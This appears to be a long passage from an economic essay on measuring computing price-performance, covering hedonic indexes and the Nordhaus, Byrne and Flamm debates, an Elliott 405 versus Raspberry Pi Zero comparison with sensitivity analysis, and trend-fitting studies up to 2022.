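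Moravec's formula also uses the 405's word length of 32 bits, its minimum fast memory of 320 words, or 10,240 bits, and its multiplication time of 33 word times, or 3.37 milliseconds. The numerator is 6 + 13.3 + 16 = 35.3. With well-placed additions, which take 0.306 milliseconds each, the denominator is (7 × 0.306 + 3.37)/8 = 0.689 milliseconds. The 405 therefore scores about 51,300, meaning it did the work of about that many people with pencil and paper. With badly placed additions, and no extra waiting for multiplications, it scores 17,800. The median machine of the 1950s in Nordhaus's data scores 118,000, so a score in the tens of thousands is believable for a small business computer that worked one bit at a time.

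At £8.50 an hour, a million of Moravec's units cost between £0.046 and £0.13. A unit is much less work than an addition on the 405, so these prices must never appear in the same series as prices for additions. As expected, memory makes little difference to Moravec's score. Including the drum would multiply the memory by almost 14 but raise the score by only about 11 percent. In Knight's formula, as printed in 2007, it would multiply the score by almost 14.

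Nordhaus also gives a rough conversion rate of 475 units per FLOP, which would put the 405 at 37 to 108 FLOP/s. He derived that rate for machines of about 2006, so it gives at best an order-of-magnitude estimate for the 405, which had no floating-point instructions.

### Hedonic price indexes

Most price statisticians take another route. Instead of choosing one measure of output, they let the market show what each feature of a computer is worth. They collect the prices and features of many models and fit an equation such as:

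ln *P* = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *dD* + *e*

Here *P* is a computer model's price, the *X*s are features such as speed and memory, and *D* is 1 for models sold in the later of two years and 0 for those sold in the earlier one. The *b*s estimate what buyers pay for each feature, and *e* is the variation in price that the other terms don't account for. The coefficient *d* is the change in price for a computer whose features stay the same. Linking these changes from year to year gives a hedonic price index.

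An invented example from Triplett shows how this differs from price-performance. A $400,000 computer is replaced by one that costs $600,000 and performs 1.5 times as well. Suppose the market data show that each 1 percent of extra performance adds 0.7 percent to the old price. The 50 percent improvement is then worth 35 percent more, and the index is 600/(400 × 1.35) = 1.11, a price rise of 11 percent. Price per unit of performance is unchanged, since 600/1.5 = 400. If the new machine performs 1.8 times as well, the index falls by 4 percent while the price per unit of performance falls by 17 percent. The two methods agree only if buyers pay in proportion to performance. Triplett expects them not to, partly because the cost of a computer centre did not rise in proportion to its power.

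Gregory Chow pioneered the method for computers in 1967 in research at IBM, using multiplication time, memory size and access time as the features. Jorgenson reports that Chow found prices fell by more than 20 percent a year from 1960 to 1965. Gordon's *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (1987) combined Chow's data with three other sets to cover 1951 to 1984. The Shape of Code quotes an index by Gordon in which mainframe prices fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983. The index fell further than the prices buyers saw because it combines changes in price with changes in speed, memory and other features.

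In 1985 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, adopted hedonic indexes, developed with IBM, for mainframes, disk drives, printers and displays. No other country had yet used such indexes for computers. Edward Denison, who had run the national accounts at the BEA until 1982, sharply attacked the change, and the bureau's director, Allan Young, defended it in print.

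### The dispute over performance

Nordhaus objects that official indexes price the parts of a computer rather than what it does. A regression that the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed in 1999 for desktop computers included clock speed, memory, disk size, and whether the machine came with speakers or a fax modem, but no benchmark. In the 2002 paper, Nordhaus adds that the values such regressions assign to features are unstable. In a careful study of personal computers by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, the coefficient on speed changed more than tenfold from year to year. Their estimates of the yearly price fall from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7 to 36.6 percent, depending on the specification.

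These choices make a very large difference. For 1969 to 2004, Nordhaus gives two figures for the official fall in computer prices after inflation, 18.7 percent a year in a table and 23 percent in the text. His own index falls by about 51 percent a year on the logarithmic scale. Over 35 years, the official rates compound to a factor of roughly 700 to 3,100, and his rate to about 50 million.

Part of this gap arises because an index for whole computers also covers everything besides the processor. Suppose that computation makes up a quarter of spending and gets 48 percent cheaper a year, while everything else gets 10 percent cheaper. The index for the whole computer then falls by about 20 percent a year, which is accurate for computers but much too slow to use as a price of computation.

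Triplett concedes much of the remaining criticism. Economists had used weighted mixes of instructions to measure the speed of mainframes, but returned to clock speed for personal computers, which he calls a step backward. He also asks how much the choice of measure matters. Paul Chwelos built two price indexes for laptops, one from benchmarks and one from technical features, and found that prices fell by 39.6 and 39.3 percent a year, respectively. The close agreement is strong evidence that features can stand in for performance, but only if the list of features is good enough. Chwelos's list included cache memory (a small, fast store close to the processor) and the generation of the chip, and Triplett doubts that simpler regressions would do as well.

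Heat soon stopped clock speeds from rising, which tested this. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) compares the methods on Intel's desktop processors. It uses Intel's list prices for the first four quarters after a chip's launch and controls for quality either with SPEC scores or with features such as clock speed and number of cores. It also gives the official producer price index, which at that time followed the prices of unchanged models.

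| Yearly price fall (percent) | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC scores | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Hedonic, chip features | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| Official producer price index | 48 | 26 | 6 |

Until 2004 the regression gave similar results whether it used benchmark scores or chip features. After that, chips kept improving on the benchmark while their clock speeds stopped rising, so the features no longer captured the improvement. The official index had a further problem because it followed the prices of unchanged models. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20 percent of those launched from 2010 to 2012. If the prices of existing models don't change, the index shows no fall, even when a better chip arrives at the same price.

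In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2018) disputes this reading. A small set of chip features explains 99 percent of the variation in benchmark scores between processors, so Flamm sees no reason to leave them out of a price equation. Most of these features also affect what a chip costs to make. Flamm's feature-based index fell by only about 3 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

The two sides also disagree about whether customers actually paid Intel's list prices. Byrne and colleagues suspect that large customers received growing discounts on older chips, which is one reason they use only early prices. Flamm tested the idea with 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 processors and found no change after 2006 in how retail prices followed list prices. This is evidence against a market-wide split between list and actual prices, but the prices small buyers paid don't show what Dell or Hewlett-Packard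 paid. Byrne and colleagues also argue that even if old chips stayed at their launch prices, few people would have bought them, so an index that counts every model equally would give them too much weight.

For anyone interested in computing rather than in chips, Byrne and colleagues make the better case in preferring scores to features. Flamm's 99 percent shows that features can predict performance, but not that a regression on prices will give each feature the weight it has in performance. The two hedonic rows above suggest that it didn't.

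Their preferred index fell faster than the price of computation. The average SPEC score of new desktop chips rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, while the list prices of new chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. These rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year, compared with 42 to 46 percent in the index. The index fell faster because, from 2006 on, a chip with a 10 percent higher score sold for 22 to 31 percent more, so the regression treats each gain in speed as a much larger gain in quality. The 31 percent figure is the right one for a developer who needs a certain number of operations and doesn't mind whether they come from one fast chip or several slower ones.

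## Comparing two machines: the Elliott 405 and the Raspberry Pi

The Raspberry Pi Zero is a bare computer board measuring 65 by 30 millimetres, which the British organisation Raspberry Pi launched in November 2015 for $5. Within days, Twitter users had posted a picture of one in front of the Norwich building where the Elliott 405 arrived in 1957. The picture prompted the table by Spinellis. Evertiq's *We've come a long way baby*, an item in the electronics trade press, shared the picture but said the comparison "might be a bit unfair". The two machines' prices, speeds and dates are enough to calculate an average rate of progress.

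### The calculation

The average 405 cost £85,000 in 1957. At the fixed exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, that was $238,000, or 47,600 times the price of the Pi Zero.

The 405 needed at least 0.306 milliseconds for an instruction such as adding two 32-bit numbers. The Pi Zero's processor also handles 32-bit numbers, and its clock ticks a billion times a second. If it completes one addition per tick, each addition takes a nanosecond, making it 306,000 times as fast as the 405. Carleton University's *Raspberry Pi Zero*, a museum catalogue entry, gives the same speed, about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), but this rating may just restate the clock frequency. Both times are best cases, because both machines lose time waiting for memory.

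Multiplying the two ratios gives the rise in price-performance:

47,600 × 306,000 ≈ 1.46 × 10¹⁰

The base-two logarithm of that number, 33.8, is the number of doublings. Over the 58 years from 1957 to 2015, that is one doubling every 1.7 years, or growth of about 50 percent a year.

Steven Pemberton, a computer scientist at the Dutch research institute CWI, compares the same two machines in his talk *On the 60th Anniversary of the First Municipal Computer*. He puts the total improvement at a million million, about 69 times the result above. A factor of 3.3 comes from the speed ratio, which he rounds to a million after taking the 405's times from the faulty figures discussed earlier. The remaining factor of 21 comes mostly from inflation, because he converts £85,000 into £2 million to £7 million in 2015 money. Even so, his total implies a doubling every 1.5 years, close to the 1.7 years implied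 by the result above.

Pemberton also calculates that if Norwich had run its 405 day and night for ten years, a Pi Zero could do the same work in about five minutes. At the corrected speed ratio, it would need 17 minutes. The ten-year run is hypothetical, but a reader commenting below the Norfolk Record Office's account claimed that it happened, and may have got the figure from Pemberton's talk. The machine actually served for four and a half years. A Pi Zero at full speed would need less than two minutes to do the work of those years, at 2,000 hours a year.

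### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Total factor | Doublings | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 33.8 | 1.7 |
| Slow instruction time as published, 10.71 ms | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 38.9 | 1.5 |
| Slow addition time, corrected, 1.785 ms | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ | 36.3 | 1.6 |
| 405 price of £50,000 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 33.0 | 1.8 |
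| Prices in pounds, £85,000 and £4 | 6.5 × 10⁹ | 32.6 | 1.8 |
| Prices in 2015 pounds, £2 million and £4 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 37.2 | 1.6 |
| Moravec's index in place of additions | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ | 35.5 | 1.6 |
| Memory in place of speed, 405's delay lines | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 34.2 | 1.7 |
| Memory in place of speed, 405's drum | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 30.5 | 1.9 |
| Working system for $50 in place of a bare board | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 30.4 | 1.9 |

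The choice of currency matters because the pound fell from $2.80 to about $1.50 between the two dates. A British buyer therefore saw a smaller fall in price than an American did, and paid slightly more for the board, since £4 was about $6. The inflation row uses the lower of Pemberton's two figures. The higher figure, £7 million, probably reflects growth in incomes rather than prices, and using it would shorten the doubling time to 1.5 years.

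The Pi Zero has 512 megabytes, or 2³² bits, of memory, so the numerator in Moravec's index is 6 + 32 + 16 = 54. If additions and multiplications each take a nanosecond, the board scores 5.4 × 10¹⁰, about a million times the 405's 51,300. The delay-line row is the better of the two memory comparisons, because the drum worked more like a disk.

### Why the doubling time barely moves

The total factor in the table varies by more than 300, while the doubling time stays between 1.5 and 1.9 years. The reason is the logarithm. Let *R* be the total factor and *n* the number of years. The doubling time is

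*T* = *n* / log₂ *R*

Now suppose that the true factor is *k* times *R*. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the corrected doubling time is

*T*′ = *n* / (log₂ *R* + log₂ *k*)

An error that multiplies the total by *k* adds only log₂ *k* to the number of doublings. A twofold error changes the count of 33.8 doublings by one. A tenfold error changes it by 3.3, which changes the doubling time by about a tenth. The total would have to be 27 times too high for the true doubling time to be two years, or 20 million times too low for it to be one year.

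Even if all the errors point the same way, the doubling time changes fairly little. If Norwich paid £50,000, the 405 overlapped its additions so that each took 0.153 milliseconds, and the Pi Zero cost $50, then price-performance rose by a factor of 430 million, doubling every 2.0 years. If the 405 instead cost £7 million in 2015 money and its programmers always put the numbers in the wrong places, the factor is 3.1 × 10¹² and the doubling time is 1.4 years. The second factor is more than 7,000 times the first.

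The estimate is this stable because the comparison spans 58 years. Five years at the same pace would contain only 2.9 doublings, so a twofold error in the price or speed of one machine could put the doubling time anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 years. Such errors therefore matter much more in a comparison of two recent chips.

A reader who needs the total also can't calculate it accurately from a rounded doubling time, because small differences compound. Rounding 1.72 years to 1.7 and calculating back gives 1.9 × 10¹⁰, which is 28 percent too high. Over the whole period, doubling times of 1.5 and 1.9 years give totals that differ by a factor of about 280.

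### What two points leave open

The calculation gives an average, which different paths between the endpoints could produce. For example, two invented histories both contain 33.8 doublings by 2015. In the first, price-performance doubles every year until 1982 and then every 3.8 years. In the second, it doubles every 3.8 years until 1990 and then every year. The table continues each history for ten more years at its latest pace, with price-performance in 1957 set to 1.

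| Year | Fast start | Late surge |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1 | 1 |
| 1982 | 34 million | 100 |
| 1990 | 150 million | 430 |
| 2015 | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| 2025 | 92 billion | 15 trillion |

Someone who knew only the 405 and the Pi Zero would calculate a doubling time of 1.7 years for both histories, although price-performance never grew at that rate in either. The two histories' forecasts for 2025 differ by a factor of more than 160. Choosing between them requires data on machines from the years in between, and more accurate prices or speeds for the 405 and the Pi Zero would not help.

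Computing costs also fell unevenly. Nordhaus's estimates for each decade after 1945 imply doubling times ranging from 0.9 years between 1985 and 1995 to 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985. The average rate up to 2015 implied a 17-fold improvement by 2022, but GPU price-performance doubled about every 3.7 years and improved less than fourfold. Some Raspberry Pi boards even rose in price in 2025 and 2026.

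A different pair of machines gives a different average. *Raspberry Pi 400 vs ZX Spectrum* (Spinellis, 2020) compares a British home computer of 1982 with a Raspberry Pi built into a keyboard. The basic Spectrum cost £125 and had 16 kilobytes of memory, while the Pi 400 of 2020 cost £94 and had 4 gigabytes, so memory per pound doubled every 2.1 years. The clock rate rose from 3.5 MHz to 1.8 GHz and the number of processor cores from one to four, so clock ticks per pound doubled only every 3.3 years.

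Counting clock ticks understates the gain, because the Spectrum's 8-bit processor needed at least sixteen of them to add two 32-bit numbers. If we allow for that and assume that each core of the Pi 400 does one addition per tick, the doubling time is 2.5 years. This calculation is the closest match to the method used for the 405, but the doubling time is still much longer than 1.7 years. That may be partly because the Spectrum was already a cheap machine for the mass market. The comparison also suggests that progress was slow after 1982, although that period includes the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data.

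### A business system and a bare board

The price of a 405 covered cabinets for storage, input, output and power as well as a processor. The Pi Zero has no built-in storage or network port. Android Authority's *Raspberry Pi Zero review* notes that it won't start without a microSD card, which the buyer had to supply. Orphanides, in *Raspberry Pi Zero review*, lists cables, input devices and a monitor as other possible extras. Higginbotham (2015), in *What Two Computers That Cost Less Than a Movie Ticket Say About Innovation*, writes that the board "isn't quite a full-fledged computer". The $50 in the sensitivity table is a round allowance for a card, adapters, a power supply and a keyboard, without a monitor.

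Even the $5 price was hard to get. Raspberry Pi announced that it had built several tens of thousands of boards and expected demand to exceed supply. Buyers commenting below the announcement reported that one American shop charged $5 for the first board but $10 each for two or more, that another seller charged $10 for postage, and that a distributor asked $23. The Carleton catalogue gives the launch price as $20, with $5 applying only in the United States. At $20, the comparison has two fewer doublings, and the doubling time becomes 1.8 years.

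Raspberry Pi also gave the board away on the cover of its magazine, The MagPi. Counting that copy as free would make its price-performance infinite, because performance would be divided by a price of zero. This extreme case shows the problem with using a promotional price, which need not cover the cost of making and distributing a machine.

The low price was a design goal. In The MagPi's *Making Pi Zero*, Eben Upton, who ran Raspberry Pi's trading arm, recalled telling Google's Eric Schmidt in 2013 about plans for a more powerful and more expensive model. Schmidt told him the idea was ridiculous. A board designed to be as cheap as possible is unlikely to be typical of the market.

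The Pi Zero's advantage in computing per dollar over other small boards that Raspberry Pi sold in the same year depends on which board it is compared with. In Expert Reviews' *Raspberry Pi Zero review*, it took 358 seconds to complete a processor test that the Raspberry Pi 2 finished in 74. If the Pi 2 cost $35, the top of the range that Raspberry Pi quotes for its earlier boards, it was 4.8 times as fast for seven times the price, so the Pi Zero offered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. Older boards took 500 seconds, so the Pi Zero offered seven times as much computing per dollar as an older board that cost five times as much.

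*Roy Longbottom Pits 1976's Cray-1 Supercomputer Against the Raspberry Pi Single-Board Computer* reports on tests of the original Raspberry Pi, whose processor is the same type as the Pi Zero's but runs at 700 MHz. The Pi's clock is 8.75 times as fast as the Cray-1's 80 MHz clock, but it ran the test programs 1.6 to 15.7 times as fast, depending on the program. The single figure of 306,000 for the 405 and the Pi Zero would probably become a similar range if anyone could run the same programs on both.

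Storing files and printing mattered as much to a city treasurer as addition, and the ratios for them are very different. Spinellis's table compares a 1.2-megabyte film reel with a typical 8-gigabyte card, a factor of about 6,700. It lists output as 25 characters a second for the 405 and 373 megabytes a second for the Pi Zero, a factor of 15 million. But the Pi's figure is the rate at which it sends video to a screen, so it doesn't measure printing speed. A Pi Zero connected to an ordinary printer would produce Norwich's bills faster than the 405 did, but by far less than a factor of 15 million.

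Labour is harder to compare. Pemberton says that customers who leased a computer in the 1950s got programmers with it at no extra charge. Where that happened, part of the machine's price covered people's time, which has not become cheaper. The Pi Zero came with a free operating system but no programmers, so someone had to write or adapt software before it could run a payroll.

### Other machines of the 1950s

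The 405 was a business computer, so the IBM 704, a leading scientific machine, might seem a fairer starting point for comparing arithmetic. It cost $2 million and had 123 customers, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*. *IBM 704* (1961), part of a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), lists a typical system at $1,994,000 and up, and gives 24 microseconds for an addition, including fetching the number from memory.

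The next table also includes the Elliott 402, the scientific computer from the 405's own maker.

| Machine | Price | Time per addition (microseconds) | Additions per second per dollar | Doubling time to the Pi Zero (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott 402, 1955 | $75,600 | 204 | 0.065 | 1.9 |
| IBM 704, 1956 | $1,994,000 | 24 | 0.021 | 1.8 |
| Elliott 405, 1957, numbers well placed | $238,000 | 306 | 0.014 | 1.7 |
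| Elliott 405, 1957, numbers badly placed | $238,000 | 1,785 | 0.0024 | 1.6 |

The 704 was nearly 13 times as fast as the 405 at its best and cost 8.4 times as much, so it did about 1.5 times as many additions per dollar. If Norwich paid only £50,000, its 405 was slightly better value than the 704. The 704's memory consisted of small magnetic rings, called cores, and the processor could reach any word in 12 microseconds, so the programmer did not have to place numbers to suit the timing of circulating pulses. Compared with a 405 whose numbers were badly placed, the 704 did nearly nine times as many additions per dollar.

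Rents provide a check on these purchase prices. A typical 704 rented for $44,000 a month, and a US Air Force contract in the BRL survey allowed 176 hours of use a month at the basic rate. That comes to $250 an hour, or $1.67 for a million additions, which is close to the £0.72 ($2.02) calculated earlier for the 405. The 704's true advantage was somewhat larger, because its rent included maintenance and the 405 figure does not.

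For scientific work, the gap was wider than any of these figures, because the 704 had circuits for floating-point arithmetic and the 405 did not. The 704 could do a floating-point addition in 84 microseconds, not counting memory access, which is a rate of up to about 12,000 FLOP/s.

The 402's figures, which make it look like the best bargain of all, overstate its value. According to Our Computer Heritage, only 15 words of its storage were immediately accessible. Everything else was on a drum, where reaching a badly placed number could take thousands of microseconds. The 402 also lacked the film store that makes up a third of the cabinets in the reconstructed Norwich system. A buyer who needed only arithmetic would not have paid for a film store.

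The comparison could have started from a machine that offered much worse value. *CPU performance*, a list kept by the German physics laboratory GSI, draws on Knight's measurements, which include input and output. It rates the 704 at 6,350 operations a second for $1.71 million, and the NCR 303 of 1954 at 5.4 operations a second for $191,755. The 704 therefore provided about 130 times as many operations per second per dollar as the NCR 303, which was only two years older. That is seven doublings, and two years of ordinary progress would explain about one of them.

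Part of the spread follows Grosch's law, a rule of the time that a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost, so a machine at twice the price does four times the work. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) reanalysed Knight's data to test the law. For commercial operations on machines from 1950 to 1961, Knight had found an exponent of 2.18 and the new analysis found 2.38, both above the law's 2, so large machines were an even better bargain than the law implied. For scientific operations the two exponents are far apart, at 1.92 and 3.56, and one of the analyses may contain a big mistake, according to the article.

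By Grosch's law, the 704, at 8.4 times the price of a 405, should have been about 70 times as fast. It was 13 times as fast when the 405's numbers were well placed in memory and 74 times as fast when they were badly placed.

This pattern later reversed. Nordhaus found that by the early 2000s, computing on a supercomputer cost many times as much as on a personal computer. The Norwich picture therefore pairs a fairly small machine from a time when small machines were poor value with a very small one from a time when they were good value, which exaggerates the fall in price. It would be better to compare the best-value machines available to the same kind of buyer at both dates, or the median machines, and to say which.

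### Moore's law and the photograph

The comparison between the two machines spans valves, separate transistors and integrated circuits. It isn't strictly an illustration of Moore's law, although people often use it as one, since the 405 had no chips and reached Norwich two years before Moore's own trend line begins.

Prices were also falling fast before chips existed, so the growing number of components on a chip can't have caused that early fall. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computation fell 45 percent a year on the logarithmic scale between 1945 and 1955, halving about every year and a half.

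The result of 1.7 years lies between the 18 months that people often attribute to Moore and the two years he settled on, but this is weak confirmation of Moore's law, because any total improvement from about 540 million to 440 billion times over 58 years gives a doubling time in that range. Pemberton remarks that an improvement of a million million is about what Moore's law would predict. It is roughly what the 18-month version gives, but nearly 1,900 times what the two-year version gives.

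The photograph conveys the difference in size best, and that comparison needs no exchange rate or benchmark. Nine cabinets of the 405 filled about 6.6 cubic metres, around 630,000 times the volume of a Pi Zero, and weighed about 145,000 times as much. The photograph also gives an accurate impression of how far the price of computing fell. Even under the cautious assumptions used above, a dollar bought more than 400 million times as many additions in 2015 as in 1957. Elliott seems to have built 33 of its 405s, for councils, banks and large companies. Raspberry Pi had tens of thousands of boards ready on the first day and gave some of them away with a magazine.

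## Fitting a trend to many machines

Comparing the Elliott 405 with the Raspberry Pi Zero shows the average pace of progress from 1957 to 2015, but not how the pace changed. To find that out, economists collect prices and speeds for hundreds of machines and fit a trend to them. Nordhaus did this for calculating devices from 1850 to 2006, and Coyle and Hampton continued the work to 2022 for processors. Other writers have fitted a steeper curve to similar data, and forecasts for 2030 from such a curve are about a hundred times higher than those from a steady trend.

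### Building the series

Fitting a trend requires machines whose price and speed are both on record, and Nordhaus found 253. For computers built between 1945 and 1961, he relied mainly on the US Army surveys that also list the IBM 704. For later ones, he used Knight's articles and an online list kept by John McCallum. He considers the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of the same machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. Some of the evidence comes from a single event, such as a 1946 contest in Tokyo where an abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus concluded that a champion with an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as someone using pencil and paper, but judging by Japanese licensing exams, the lowest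 grade of licensed abacus user was only 10 percent faster than pencil and paper.

The machines' scores must then be put on a common scale, because testers replace their benchmarks every few years. Researchers usually link the old and new benchmarks through a machine that was tested on both. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 edition of one SPEC test and 9.86 on the 2017 edition, so Coyle and Hampton multiplied all 2017 scores on that test by 83/9.86, or 8.4. This assumes that the ratio between two machines' scores is the same on both editions, and SPEC warns that no conversion formula works for every system. An error in the conversion raises or lowers all later scores by the same proportion and, as in the comparison of two machines, matters less over a longer period.

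Both studies convert prices to constant dollars and spread them over a machine's working hours using Nordhaus's 2007 rates for interest and depreciation. Because these rates are constant, they multiply every machine's capital cost by the same number and do not affect how fast that cost falls. When Coyle and Hampton instead let the interest rate fall gradually from 10 to 3 percent, the estimated average improvement in processors after 2015 rose from 3 to 5 percent a year.

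The last step is to fit straight lines to the logarithm of the price, with a possible change of slope at chosen dates. Nordhaus uses this equation:

ln *P* = *a* + *b* × year + *c*₁ × (years since 1945) + *c*₂ × (years since 1955) + … + *e*

Here *P* is the price of computing in constant dollars, and each "years since" term is zero before its date. The slope is *b* before 1945, *b* + *c*₁ from 1945 to 1955, and so on, so each *c* measures the change in slope at a break. For 1985 to 1995, the slope is −0.006 − 0.445 + 0.026 + 0.062 + 0.147 − 0.527 = −0.743, so the natural log of the price fell by 0.743 a year. The lines meet at the breaks, so the method cannot represent a sudden jump in price.

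### Which machines to include

An analyst can plot every machine, only the best available at each date, or an average weighted by sales. Nordhaus fits his lines to all the machines with usable data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, keep only machines that outperformed every earlier one in their data. This is practical because the best computers are well known, while nobody has a complete list of those ever sold. *transcending moores law* (2009), a blog post about a similar chart, likewise describes each dot as an attempt to build the best computer with the tools of the day.

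A series of records can never go down, so if computing becomes more expensive for five years, the chart has no new dots for those years. Each record also depends on a single machine, so one price that is too low can keep several years of real progress off the chart.

The choice between fitting typical machines and fitting the best ones matters most when machines differ widely in value. In the 1950s the IBM 704 offered about 130 times as much computing per dollar as the NCR 303, but in the 2002 version of his paper Nordhaus found little difference among the machines of the previous decade. As the worst machines catch up, the average improves faster than the best. If the typical machine rose from a tenth of the best machine's value to nearly all of it over fifty years, that alone would add 4.6 percentage points a year to the typical machine's growth rate, measured in natural logs. The choice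 still matters for GPUs, since Epoch AI estimated a doubling time nearly a year shorter for typical research chips than for the fastest ones.

Weighting by sales comes closest to what buyers pay, but it mixes price cuts on individual machines with a shift toward cheaper machines. Suppose a calculation costs $10 on an ordinary processor and $2 on a GPU, and neither price changes. If the share of work done on GPUs rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average cost still falls from $9.20 to $6.00.

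Coyle and Hampton had no sales figures, so they tried several assumptions about how quickly GPUs spread. Each combined GPUs with ordinary processors, whose price-performance improved by only 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. If the GPU share started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 percent a year, the combined improvement was 4 percent a year. If the share grew by 30 percent a year, the improvement was 21 percent, slightly faster than for GPUs alone, because buyers were also moving to the cheaper chip. Using the shares of computing in a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers gave 15 percent. The result for recent years therefore depends more on the assumed shares than on any measurement of the chips.

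### Nordhaus's results for 1850 to 2006

Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation, or nearly 43 halvings. Almost all of the fall came after the Second World War. Nordhaus found that a single change of trend fits the data best in 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Before 1945 the fitted price falls by 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Machines did make calculation faster in that period. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk using one of its adding machines could add a column in a minute and a half, compared with nine minutes by hand. But the machine cost money too, and a single sixfold gain is small when spread over a century.

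| Period | Yearly price fall (natural-log percent) | Yearly growth in computing per dollar (ordinary percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 57 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 53 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 44 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 24 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 110 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 84 |

Only two of the six changes of pace in the table are statistically significant, the accelerations of 1945 and 1985. The others, including the difference between 45 and 42 percent, could be due to chance. Nordhaus concludes that improvement was fastest in 1945–1955 and 1985–1995, but in this regression the second-fastest period is the years after 1995.

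Nordhaus also calculated growth from the median machine of each decade, which gives yearly price falls of 29 to 74 percent in natural logs. Both methods show slower progress at some point between 1960 and 1985, but the start and severity of the slowdown differ between them. He could not find the cause.

The total depends heavily on the final year. The 2002 version gave a 600-billion-fold improvement, about a twelfth of the later figure. Four more years at the pace of 1995–2006 would multiply the total by 11, which accounts for nearly all of the difference, although Nordhaus also revised the data and methods between versions.

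Price levels are less reliable than growth rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that the vertical axis of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 draft is about seven orders of magnitude away from other sources, including Moravec's long-run series. A price read off that chart would be wrong by a factor of about ten million, but the error doesn't affect the growth rates, because a mislabelled axis shifts every point equally and leaves the slope unchanged.

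### A misprint in the figure for the 1950s

One price in the 2007 paper is wrong by a factor of 100. Nordhaus lists the median cost of a million computations, in 2006 dollars, as $25.70 for the 1940s, $76.40 for the 1950s and $0.0338 for the 1960s. By these figures, computing became three times as expensive in the decade when commercial computers appeared. But the paper's next table shows prices falling by 38.9 percent a year from the 1940s to the 1950s and by 42.7 percent a year from the 1950s to the 1960s.

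The printed 1950s price of 7.64E+01 should almost certainly be 7.64E−01, or 76 cents, judging by the paper's other numbers. Median computing power rose from 1,670 to 118,000 units between the 1940s and the 1950s, at a stated rate of 47.2 percent a year. At that rate, the rise would take ln(118,000/1,670)/0.472 = 9.0 years. Over those nine years, a price falling at a rate of 38.9 percent a year would drop from $25.70 to $0.77. Working backwards from the 1960s, with a gap of 7.3 years, gives $0.76.

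The Elliott 405 provides an independent check. In the worked example above, a million of Moravec's units cost between £0.046 and £0.13 on that machine. That is about $0.80 to $2.20 in 2006 dollars, at $2.80 to the pound and with roughly sixfold inflation. These figures make a median of 76 cents for the decade believable, whereas a median of $76 would make a slow business computer some 35 to 100 times better value than the typical machine of its time.

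The same test reveals a second misprint. The table gives the labour cost of computing in the 1980s as 3.27E−05 hours, which would mean almost no progress since the 1970s. The figure should be 3.27E−06 to match the stated fall of 28.5 percent a year. Neither error affects the regression, but anyone who copies the table into a spreadsheet will get a false jump in the 1950s and a false stall in the 1980s.

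### Coyle and Hampton's extension to 2022

Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC scores to the launch prices of processors. They used four tests, two with integers and two with floating-point numbers. In each pair, one test measures speed (the time to finish a single task) and the other measures throughput (the number of tasks finished in a given time). A processor with many cores does well on throughput because its cores can work on separate tasks.

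The rates are in base-ten logarithms and average 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 percent for the three periods. The next table converts them to ordinary yearly growth in computing per dollar.

| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, throughput | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Integer, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating-point, throughput | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating-point, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
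| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |

On average, the doubling time lengthened from 1.5 years to 3.4 years and then to 21 years. Over the whole period, throughput per dollar rose about 430- to 530-fold, while single-task speed per dollar rose only 15- to 22-fold. A buyer whose work can be split into many independent tasks therefore gained at least 19 times as much as one whose work cannot.

Coyle and Hampton analysed Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs and found that price-performance grew by 39 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 21 percent a year from then until 2022. Amazon's UK prices for rented computing, adjusted for speed, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the middle of the decade.

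Joining Nordhaus's rates up to 2005 to the processor averages after that gives about 36 doublings between 1957 and 2015, or one every 1.6 years. Comparing the Elliott 405 with the Raspberry Pi Zero gave 33.8 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. The match is closer than should be expected, because the joined series switches from whole computers to processors and adjusts for inflation, while the basic comparison of the two machines did not adjust for inflation.

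### The floating-point test that became more expensive

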